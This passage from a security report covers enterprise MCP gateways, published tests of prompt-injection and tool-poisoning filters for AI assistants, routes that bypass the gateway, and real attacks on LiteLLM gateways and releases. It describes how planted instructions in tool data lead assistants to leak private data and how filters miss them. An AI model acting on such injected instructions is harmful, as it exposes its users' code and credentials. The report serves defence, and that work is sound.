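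Much of the account describes plans. Microsoft was "working toward" full logging of tool calls and authorisation decisions. Its "ideal state" included automatically blocking unknown servers until someone had vetted them. At the time, an employee who connected to an unapproved server got a friendly reminder and a way to register it. Microsoft reports fewer unmanaged servers and faster reviews, but doesn't say how many fewer or how much faster.

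DoorDash's figures show that a gateway can handle heavy use. The company's gateway lets teams register servers themselves because, in Kodwani and Vlasov's view, people go around any process that needs a support ticket. It tests new rate limits in a silent mode that records the calls they would have rejected, so a badly chosen limit doesn't stop anyone's work.

Uber uses a language model to turn the definitions of its internal services into MCP tool descriptions, and the owner of each service decides which tools to offer. The gateway strips personal information from results, blocks writing to critical services and logs the calls it allows.

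These accounts come from the people who built the systems, or from summaries of their talks. DoorDash and Uber don't publish counts of blocked calls, false alarms or incidents, so their figures are evidence that employees use the gateways, but little evidence of how much harm the gateways prevent.

### Tests of whether filtering works

Researchers have tested the filters, though mostly in laboratory conditions. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 17 attacks for *MCPSECBENCH* and ran each 15 times against Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cursor. They then repeated 11 of the attacks with two defences switched on: MCIP-Guardian, designed for MCP, and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks (FAN), designed for AI agents in general. Both screen the exchange while the assistant works, as a gateway's filter would, though neither is a gateway product.

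On average, MCIP-Guardian stopped 17.9% of the attacks and FAN 28.9%. The averages hide large differences:

| Attack | Stopped by MCIP-Guardian | Stopped by FAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions hidden in returned data | 55.6% | 64.4% |
| Instructions in the user's own prompt | 26.7% | 62.2% |
| Tool definition changed after approval | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Theft of data through a tool | 4.4% | 4.4% |
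| Tool poisoning | 4.4% | Not covered |

FAN doesn't cover two of the 11 attacks, and both are scored as zero in the 28.9% average. Over the nine it covers, the average is about 35%.

Both averages also seem to count only what the defence caught by itself. With MCIP-Guardian on, data theft in Claude Desktop fell from 100% of attempts to none, although the table credits the defence with 4.4% across the three hosts. Yang and colleagues explain that the defences also made the models more likely to refuse. The change in the attacker's overall success is therefore more useful to a company. For the seven attacks that come through a server, it looked like this:

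| Host | No defence | With MCIP-Guardian | With FAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Desktop | 78.1% | 48.6% | 45.7% |
| OpenAI | 75.2% | 67.6% | 50.5% |
| Cursor | 75.2% | 73.3% | 66.7% |

Even the best combination let nearly half of these attacks through. The same filter made a large difference in one host and almost none in another, so a company has to test a filter with the assistants its staff use. A few results got worse with a defence on, but this may be chance, since each comes from 15 runs.

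Simple pattern checks do about as well on tool descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* tested three: a search for instruction-like wording, a search for encoded text and a limit on length. Together they rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The wording check caught all 20. The encoding check covered only two common formats and missed ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Six of the nine false alarms came from ordinary advice to use a neighbouring tool instead.

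A false alarm rate of 7.2% is tolerable for tool descriptions, which someone reviews once. If the example company approved 300 tools, it would have to read about 22 descriptions by hand. The same rate would be too high for a check that runs on every call.

Stronger filters can disrupt live traffic by blocking harmless requests. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviews the figures that makers of such defences have published. One combination of signed tool lists, vetting by a second language model and fixed rules wrongly blocked 21.6% of harmless requests, and the share of tasks completed fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. Another defence caught 91.2% of attacks with 0.9% false alarms, but a different threshold setting raised false alarms to 38.9%. The review also found a paper whose abstract gives a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94%, while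 its table shows average reductions between 37.2% and 51.3%.

Coverage is another weak point. Shen and colleagues compared existing tools with their list of 38 threats. The two products they classed purely as runtime proxies, from Akto and Promptfoo, covered four and three of them respectively. Some threats matter far more than others, so the count understates the value of a proxy that handles the common ones, but no product came close to covering all 38.

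The NSA wrote in May 2026 that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing". It considers them a partial protection and advises particular caution with sensitive data. The tests published since then are consistent with this assessment. A filter is worth adding to limits on what each assistant can reach, but it's a poor substitute for them.

### Long tool lists

If a gateway merges its servers' tools into a single list with hundreds of entries, the model may have to read all the definitions before it does anything.

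Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, tested seven gateways. Four of them show the model the full list, and Zheng and colleagues call these flattened. The other three, which they call hierarchical, offer a few search tools with which the model finds and loads what it needs. To imitate a large company, the researchers added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to each task. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

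| | Full list | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed, no extra tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Tasks completed, 1,500 extra tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Text per model turn, no extra tools | 8,300 tokens | 9,100 tokens |
| Text per model turn, 1,500 extra tools | 233,300 tokens | 12,600 tokens |
| Time per task, no extra tools | 20.8 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| Time per task, 1,500 extra tools | 64.1 seconds | 38.7 seconds |

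When the list of tools is short, searching it only adds steps. Search becomes faster than providing the full list somewhere between 500 and 1,000 extra tools. The weaker model, GPT-5.1, did much worse with search even when there were no extra tools, completing 47.5% of its tasks compared with 75.3% with the full list.

Search also made attacks less likely to succeed. With GPT-5.4 and no extra tools, attacks planted in tools or in returned data succeeded in 47.2% of cases with a full list and 30.9% with search. Nearly all of the difference came from malicious tools, because the model never reads the definition of a tool it doesn't load. The two designs did about equally badly against instructions hidden in returned data. The Pac-Man attack on GitHub's server used such instructions, so choosing a different gateway design wouldn't have helped.

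Each figure comes from a single run, and Zheng and colleagues used the gateways' default settings. An administrator who gives each group a bundle of 30 approved tools gets most of the benefit without search. Claude Code already looks up definitions on demand, so the gateway saves less there.

### Connections that never reach the gateway

Mara can still add a second entry with GitHub's own address. Calls made through that entry would bypass the gateway, and its log would look normal. The company has to block the direct routes separately, and the method differs for each of its three services.

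The database is the easiest to restrict, because the company runs its MCP server and can set the firewall to accept connections only from the gateway. The ticket system belongs to a supplier. If it supports Enterprise-Managed Authorization and can require it, the identity provider could issue grants to the gateway and refuse every other client.

For GitHub, the company depends mostly on rules on the laptop, such as an allowlist that contains only the gateway's address. It can also block outgoing connections to the addresses of known MCP servers. Microsoft's guide to enterprise MCP patterns puts such a firewall next to the gateway. But a firewall that filters only by host name can't separate a service's MCP address from everything else on the same host, so it can also block things developers need every day.

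Proxies that intercept traffic from laptops can also miss some of it. *ShieldNet* (2026), which describes a system that looks for malicious servers by their network traffic, reports that Claude Desktop and similar clients may bypass an intercepting proxy by using QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. The system had to force the clients back to the older protocol and route all traffic through the proxy.

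Local servers don't use the network to talk to the assistant, so no network rule can send their calls to the gateway. If a local server only calls a web service, as `postmark-mcp` did, a company can move it onto its own machines and offer it as a remote server. A server that controls the browser on Mara's screen or reads files on her disk has to stay on her device, where it needs an exact entry in the device rules and preferably a sandbox. Microsoft runs its local servers in containers with tight limits on file and network access.

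Device rules control which servers the assistant may connect to, and the gateway controls what it may do there, so each covers the other's gaps fairly well. If a company installs only the gateway, users can bypass it, and its logs cover only the people who chose to use it.

### Permitted calls that do harm

The gateway's rules check who is calling which tool. In the GitHub demonstration, the owner was allowed to read the private repositories and open pull requests, so these rules would have allowed every call. The damage came from the order of the calls and the text in the last one.

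A gateway can also apply rules to the inputs of each call. The example company could refuse a pull request to a public repository, or require approval for it, once the same assistant has read private code. The gateway would have to record earlier calls and identify which repositories are public, and someone would have to write such a rule for each service. Rules for free-text inputs are harder to write. `customers_run_query` accepts any database query, so the gateway would have to analyze the query to determine whether it fetches one customer or all of them. A narrower tool that accepts a customer number and returns one record would not require that analysis.

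### One upstream account for everybody

Giving the gateway a single account at each service takes less work than setting up a separate login for every employee. If the company does this for its database, however, the database's log shows the gateway's account behind every query, whether Mara, a colleague or an attacker asked for it. Investigators would have to match each query with the gateway's log by time, which is guesswork when hundreds of people are working. Microsoft attaches an identifier to each call and carries it from the client through the gateway to the server and back, so that the records can be joined later.

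The shared account also weakens protection because it needs the combined rights of everyone who uses it. The database can't block Mara from a table that only the finance team should see, so only the gateway's rule keeps her out, and an error in that rule exposes the table. If the gateway connected with her own database account, she could read the table only if the database's permissions were wrong too.

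Even with a personal account, the ticket system's record doesn't show that an assistant acted for Mara. DoorDash plans to give each agent its own identity and issue short-lived credentials tied to the user, agent, task and tool, so that the record shows both the user and the agent.

### Delay, failure and stored credentials

Rule checks add little delay. MCP Guardian, a research system that combines logins, rate limits, pattern matching and logging, adds 3 to 4 milliseconds per request. Screening by a language model costs more. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MCIP-Guardian raised the cost of a round of testing from $0.41 to $0.76 on Claude Desktop and from $0.11 to $0.46 on Cursor, while FAN added little to the cost.

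If the gateway fails, every assistant in the company loses access to GitHub, the ticket system and the database at once. Administrators then face pressure to allow direct connections temporarily, and these exceptions tend to remain after the gateway is restored.

The gateway also stores the GitHub and ticket tokens of Mara and all her colleagues, and perhaps the credentials for a database account with very broad rights. Breaking into the gateway therefore exposes everything its users can reach, rather than only what Mara can reach from her laptop. DoorDash runs separate proxies for its internal tools and for public-facing agents, so that an intruder from the internet can't reach the internal credentials.

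## Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

The best-documented attacks of 2026 on a gateway's stored credentials involve LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from the company BerriAI. LiteLLM mainly connects a company's software to language models, translating requests from one format for any of more than 100 model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), companies use it to manage keys and costs centrally and to change providers without rewriting their software. Developers can also use it as a library inside a program, without running a gateway.

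LiteLLM can also stand in front of MCP servers and offer their tools to assistants. One installation may therefore hold credentials for models and for tools:

| What the gateway may hold | What a thief could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Keys for model providers | Run models at the company's expense |
| The master key | Administer the gateway |
| Virtual keys, which LiteLLM issues to teams and applications | Use the models and tools open to that team |
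| The login for its own database | Copy the stored keys and settings directly |
| Permissions in the company's cloud account | Reach files and other services there |
| Connections to MCP servers | Call internal tools |

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives this concentration of credentials as one of two main reasons attackers target AI systems. Wiz, which sells cloud security, found LiteLLM in roughly a third of the cloud environments in its data.

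### A failed login that let callers in

A caller normally logs in to LiteLLM with a key that LiteLLM issued. LiteLLM also let clients send an OAuth token issued for an upstream MCP server, which it forwarded. This is close to the token forwarding that the MCP specification forbids, and LiteLLM had no way to check these tokens.

The flaw CVE-2026-59822 was in the code that told the two cases apart:

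1. A request reached LiteLLM's MCP address with a token.
2. LiteLLM checked the token against its own keys, and the check failed.
3. The code assumed that the token might be meant for an upstream server.
4. It replaced the failed result with an empty identity record and let the request continue.

The empty record had no restrictions, so any invented token worked, even a single character. An upstream server that did its own login would presumably still have refused the token, so the danger was to servers that LiteLLM reached with credentials it had stored.

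Sources differ on how much access the flaw gave. Wiz's decoy study says that it gave full access to MCP, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) says that an attacker could list and call the configured tools. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), which reports a later analysis by Wiz, says that an attacker could reach only tools that the organisation had opened to everyone. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes a very similar LiteLLM flaw that likewise exposed only the servers that administrators had opened to all keys. The narrower description is more specific and probably right. If so, a company that had assigned each server to particular teams was much less exposed.

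STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) reports another mistake of the same kind in LiteLLM 1.82.3. A database error could give a caller the administrator's identity if the company running the gateway had chosen to keep accepting requests while the database was down.

### A test page that ran commands

LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings. The gateway receives the proposed entry and tries to connect. If the entry describes a local server, the gateway connects by running the command in the entry, as Cursor does, except that the command runs on the gateway's machine.

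In CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM checked that the caller's key was valid but not what role it belonged to. An employee whose key was only for chatting with a model could run any command on the gateway with the gateway's privileges, and then read everyone's credentials. OX Security had reported a similar flaw in LiteLLM among its findings on the MCP development kits.

Researchers at Horizon3.ai soon showed that attackers did not need a key either, because a separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses, let them skip the login and reach the test page. Wiz writes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the two flaws.

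| | CVE-2026-59822 | CVE-2026-42271 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The check that failed | A rejected key became an empty identity | Nobody checked the caller's role |
| What the attacker needed | Any token | Any valid key, or no key when combined with the Starlette flaw |
| First safe version | 1.84.0, from April 2026 | 1.83.7 |
| Public disclosure | 8 July 2026 | April 2026 |
| CISA listed it as exploited | 2 September 2026 | 8 June 2026 |

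BerriAI fixed the test page by restricting it to administrators. According to The Hacker News (2026), administrators can still register local servers by design, so an attacker who becomes an administrator can run programs on the gateway. The security company Obsidian did this on version 1.88.0, well after the fix. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to defend `stdio` in the development kits, but a shared gateway needs the feature less than a code editor does, because the gateway's operators can run each local server on a separate machine and connect to it over the network.

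### What decoys recorded

Wiz ran honeypots, servers that imitate real ones to record attacks, for LiteLLM and several other AI products. In results from 90 days, published in August 2026, Wiz found that attackers had used both MCP flaws.

On the test page, attackers submitted a fake local server whose command installed a program for mining cryptocurrency. The command then returned a valid MCP response, so LiteLLM reported a successful connection and an administrator would have seen a routine test that passed. Attackers received the command's output in the description of an invented tool. They deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory.

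The evidence of attacks using the login flaw is weaker. Wiz's example is a request for the list of models, sent with a one-character token, and listing models isn't an MCP function. It looks like an outsider testing whether the gateway would let them in, and Wiz doesn't report that anyone called a tool this way.

Wiz first saw attempts to exploit the flaw on 7 July, ten weeks after the fixed version came out and a day before the public notice. In the flaw's CVE entry, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), a CISA assessment still listed exploitation as "none" on 9 July. A company that waited for CISA's September listing before updating would have been open to attack for eight weeks after Wiz first saw attempts.

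Attackers can also act much faster. The security company Sysdig recorded an attempt to exploit another LiteLLM flaw 36 hours after a public database published the notice, and the attacker already knew which LiteLLM database tables held keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* counted 569 requests to a page for testing content filters on the company's decoys between 15 April and 24 May, each with a guessed master key.

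Decoys are deliberately left exposed and protect nothing, so these figures count attempts, and a single automated script can make hundreds. Wiz did not publish the number of attackers or the number of attempts on each flaw, so the study shows that people were using the flaws but not how often they succeeded against real companies.

### The scan of 3,074 public gateways

In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide. Of these, 191 required no key and would have accepted any value. The operators of the other 103, about 3.4% of the gateways scanned, had apparently never changed the example key.

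An administrator's key lets an attacker do far more than the MCP flaw exploited with an invented token. According to Expert Insights, an attacker could use the example key on versions before 1.82.0 to run code with full rights inside the gateway's container with a single request, because of a fault in how LiteLLM registered custom filters.

These gateways were still better protected than the remote MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues scanned, which lacked logins far more often. People who set up a gateway for a company probably take more care than people who put a demonstration online.

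Wiz's scan tested the key, so it can't show how many gateways had either of the two MCP flaws. It also doesn't show which gateways held real credentials or had MCP servers connected, or whether anyone had broken in. Some of the 3,074 may have been other researchers' decoys. The scan missed gateways on internal networks, where the test page was still a risk because any employee with a key could use it.

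### A working gateway that attackers emptied

Microsoft (2026) found evidence of theft when it investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that was in use. It thinks the attackers got in through the exposed gateway, probably by combining the test-page flaw with the Starlette flaw.

The attackers first read the settings that the gateway had received at startup, which included the provider keys, the master key and the database login, and sent them to their own server. They used the database login to copy the tables that held the model settings and virtual keys. They also installed cryptocurrency mining software, removed other criminals' miners from the machine, and added an SSH key so they could return.

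Microsoft doesn't name the victim or say whether anyone used the stolen keys, and it describes no calls to MCP tools. The confirmed losses are credentials and computing power. The incident shows that attackers target real gateways as well as decoys.

In the same report, Microsoft investigated two other AI products, including RAGFlow, which searches documents with a language model. Intruders changed RAGFlow so that it sent them each new provider key as a user typed it in. If a company replaced its keys before cleaning the server, the intruders would get the new ones.

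### Malicious releases of LiteLLM itself

Companies that had fixed every known flaw could still get malware from an official release. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* reports that both versions sent cloud credentials and other keys to the attackers.

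In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of data from the March theft to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). If a company's domain appears in the archive, the thieves had data connected with that company, but they didn't necessarily get into its systems.

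The second attack came on 21 October, with version 1.107.0. The malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours, and container images with the same code were available for about two and a half. The code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program there used LiteLLM. On LiteLLM gateways, it also tried to copy the provider credentials stored in the database.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million a week, or over 200,000 in the same time, so most systems were probably pinned to an older version. As with `postmark-mcp`, the number of downloads isn't the number of victims. But some thefts certainly succeeded, because within about four and a half hours the attackers were testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

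BerriAI first suspected a flaw in its own gateway. Its later analysis, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises, found a different cause:

1. On 27 May, someone at the project published a settings file that contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
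2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter that system and took a GitHub token from it. The token belonged to the owner of the project's GitHub organisation and had no limits on what it could change.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained the tokens of two more engineers.
4. The project had relaxed its release rules that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

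The agent system needed the GitHub token only to propose code changes. A token for a separate account with that one permission would have limited the attacker to submitting proposals, which an engineer could have rejected.

### One target, and one thing to repair

A gateway holds keys that would otherwise be spread over laptops and project files, so a single break-in exposes them all. Spreading the keys out is also risky, and GitGuardian's count of keys in public MCP files shows how serious the leaks can be.

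An attacker who controls a LiteLLM gateway can also attack the laptops that connect to it. A coding assistant that reaches its model through LiteLLM acts on the answers it receives, and Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates that the attacker can add tool calls to those answers. In the demonstration, the attacker gained control of a developer's machine after the developer typed only "hello". Removing keys from laptops doesn't prevent this attack.

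The argument for a gateway is that it is easier to patch. One administrator can update it for the whole company in an afternoon, whereas the fix for MCPoison had to reach every copy of Cursor. Anyone who installed LiteLLM 1.84.0 when it came out was protected from the login flaw more than two months before the first recorded attempt to exploit it. A company can also make the gateway unreachable from the internet, so that an outsider would have to get into the network before trying either flaw.

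Updating quickly is also risky, as the October release showed. A company that waits a week before installing any release would have avoided version 1.107.0, but it would still have been vulnerable to the attacker that Sysdig saw after 36 hours. Companies can reduce both risks by installing announced security fixes at once and holding other releases for a few days. An attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix, so someone should check it against the published notice before installing it.

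A private, maintained gateway seems safer than keys stored on hundreds of laptops, but a gateway that is exposed to the public internet and has gone months without updates is less safe than having no gateway.

### Flaws beyond LiteLLM

Findings about LiteLLM don't necessarily apply to other gateways. The decoys that Wiz names include no other dedicated MCP gateway, so its study can't show whether LiteLLM's competitors have comparable login flaws. LiteLLM also gets more scrutiny than most because it is popular and anyone can read its code, which Wiz searched for flaws using Claude Code. Outsiders can't search a closed commercial product in the same way, so a lack of published flaws in one is weak evidence that it is secure.

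Wiz warns that other tools have the same weakness if they test an MCP entry by running its command and an attacker can reach the test. OX Security's findings in Letta AI and LangFlow fit that description. The Starlette flaw also affected other products. *When the AI Gateway Becomes the Blast Radius* lists AI agents, model gateways and MCP servers among the exposed systems.

Even so, attention alone doesn't seem to explain LiteLLM's poor record. Obsidian Security and Check Point each found ways for a user with few rights to become an administrator. The flaws Check Point found, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, included missing permission checks and insecure password storage, which software makers have known how to prevent for years. A buyer comparing gateways should ask each maker for its past security notices and how long it took to fix each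 flaw.

### Refusing when a check fails

Both the login flaw and the database error allowed access when a check failed. A gateway should refuse access when a token is unknown, an error occurs or the database is unavailable. A database fault then stops everyone's work, which the option that STAR Labs examined was presumably meant to prevent. But for a service that holds so many credentials, an interruption is better than unauthorized access.

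A company can check this on a test copy of its gateway by sending one call with an invented key and another with a valid key while the database is off. The gateway should refuse both. The tester should also try an ordinary employee's key on every administrative page, including those for testing settings. Red Hat advises against opening any upstream server to all keys, and following that advice would have limited the damage even with the login flaw present.

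### Credentials that expire

The key that BerriAI mistakenly published in May still worked in October. If it had expired after a day, it would have been useless by June. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use one copied from a settings file, a database or a log.

BerriAI found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that logs full responses may store the token.

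Expiring credentials help much less while the intruder is still inside, since the gateway keeps fetching new ones and the intruder can keep copying them. Microsoft's advice to move provider keys from startup settings into a dedicated secret store has a similar limit. It would have stopped the first step of the attack that Microsoft investigated, but Wiz saw attackers take the master key from the running program's memory. For services that issue only permanent keys, giving each team its own key with a spending limit at least caps the bill.

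### Limiting what the gateway can reach

A gateway needs to contact only a short, known list of addresses: the model providers, the upstream MCP servers and its own database. Microsoft recommends blocking all other outgoing connections. In the break-in it investigated, this rule would have interfered with the theft of the keys, the download of the mining program and the mining itself. It would have applied to every download method the intruders tried. The rule must also cover DNS lookups, because the attackers sent data out through those too.

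The rule can't stop an intruder from using the permitted connections, for instance to call an internal MCP tool. Only narrow permissions behind the gateway help against that, as they would have with the Doris server. The gateway's own cloud permissions also matter. LiteLLM administrators can create routes to any address, and Wiz showed that someone with administrator rights could use such a route to obtain the machine's cloud credentials. If the machine has almost no cloud permissions, an intruder can do little with those credentials.

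A company that uses LiteLLM only for models can also turn off or block the gateway's MCP functions, as eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) suggests for any unused route. A company that needs both can run separate gateways for models and tools, so that a flaw in the MCP code doesn't expose the provider keys.

### Gateways that nobody listed

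A single team can install LiteLLM in an afternoon, and a trial installation with the example key may keep running after the trial ends. Neither the company's main gateway nor its rules for laptops would reveal it. The system that led to the October attack was also an experiment, and its makers had connected it to the owner's GitHub account.

Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports Check Point's warning that other AI platforms include LiteLLM, so it may run in places where nobody deliberately installed it. An inventory of gateways should therefore cover network services that respond like LiteLLM, container images, and Python environments with the `litellm` package installed. The Python environments matter even where no gateway runs, because the October malware started whenever Python did.

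Companies can also find unapproved gateways through billing, because a team's private gateway needs a provider key that somebody pays for. Comparing the company's accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud providers with its list of approved gateways may turn up one that a network scan missed, along with the name of the person who can shut it down.
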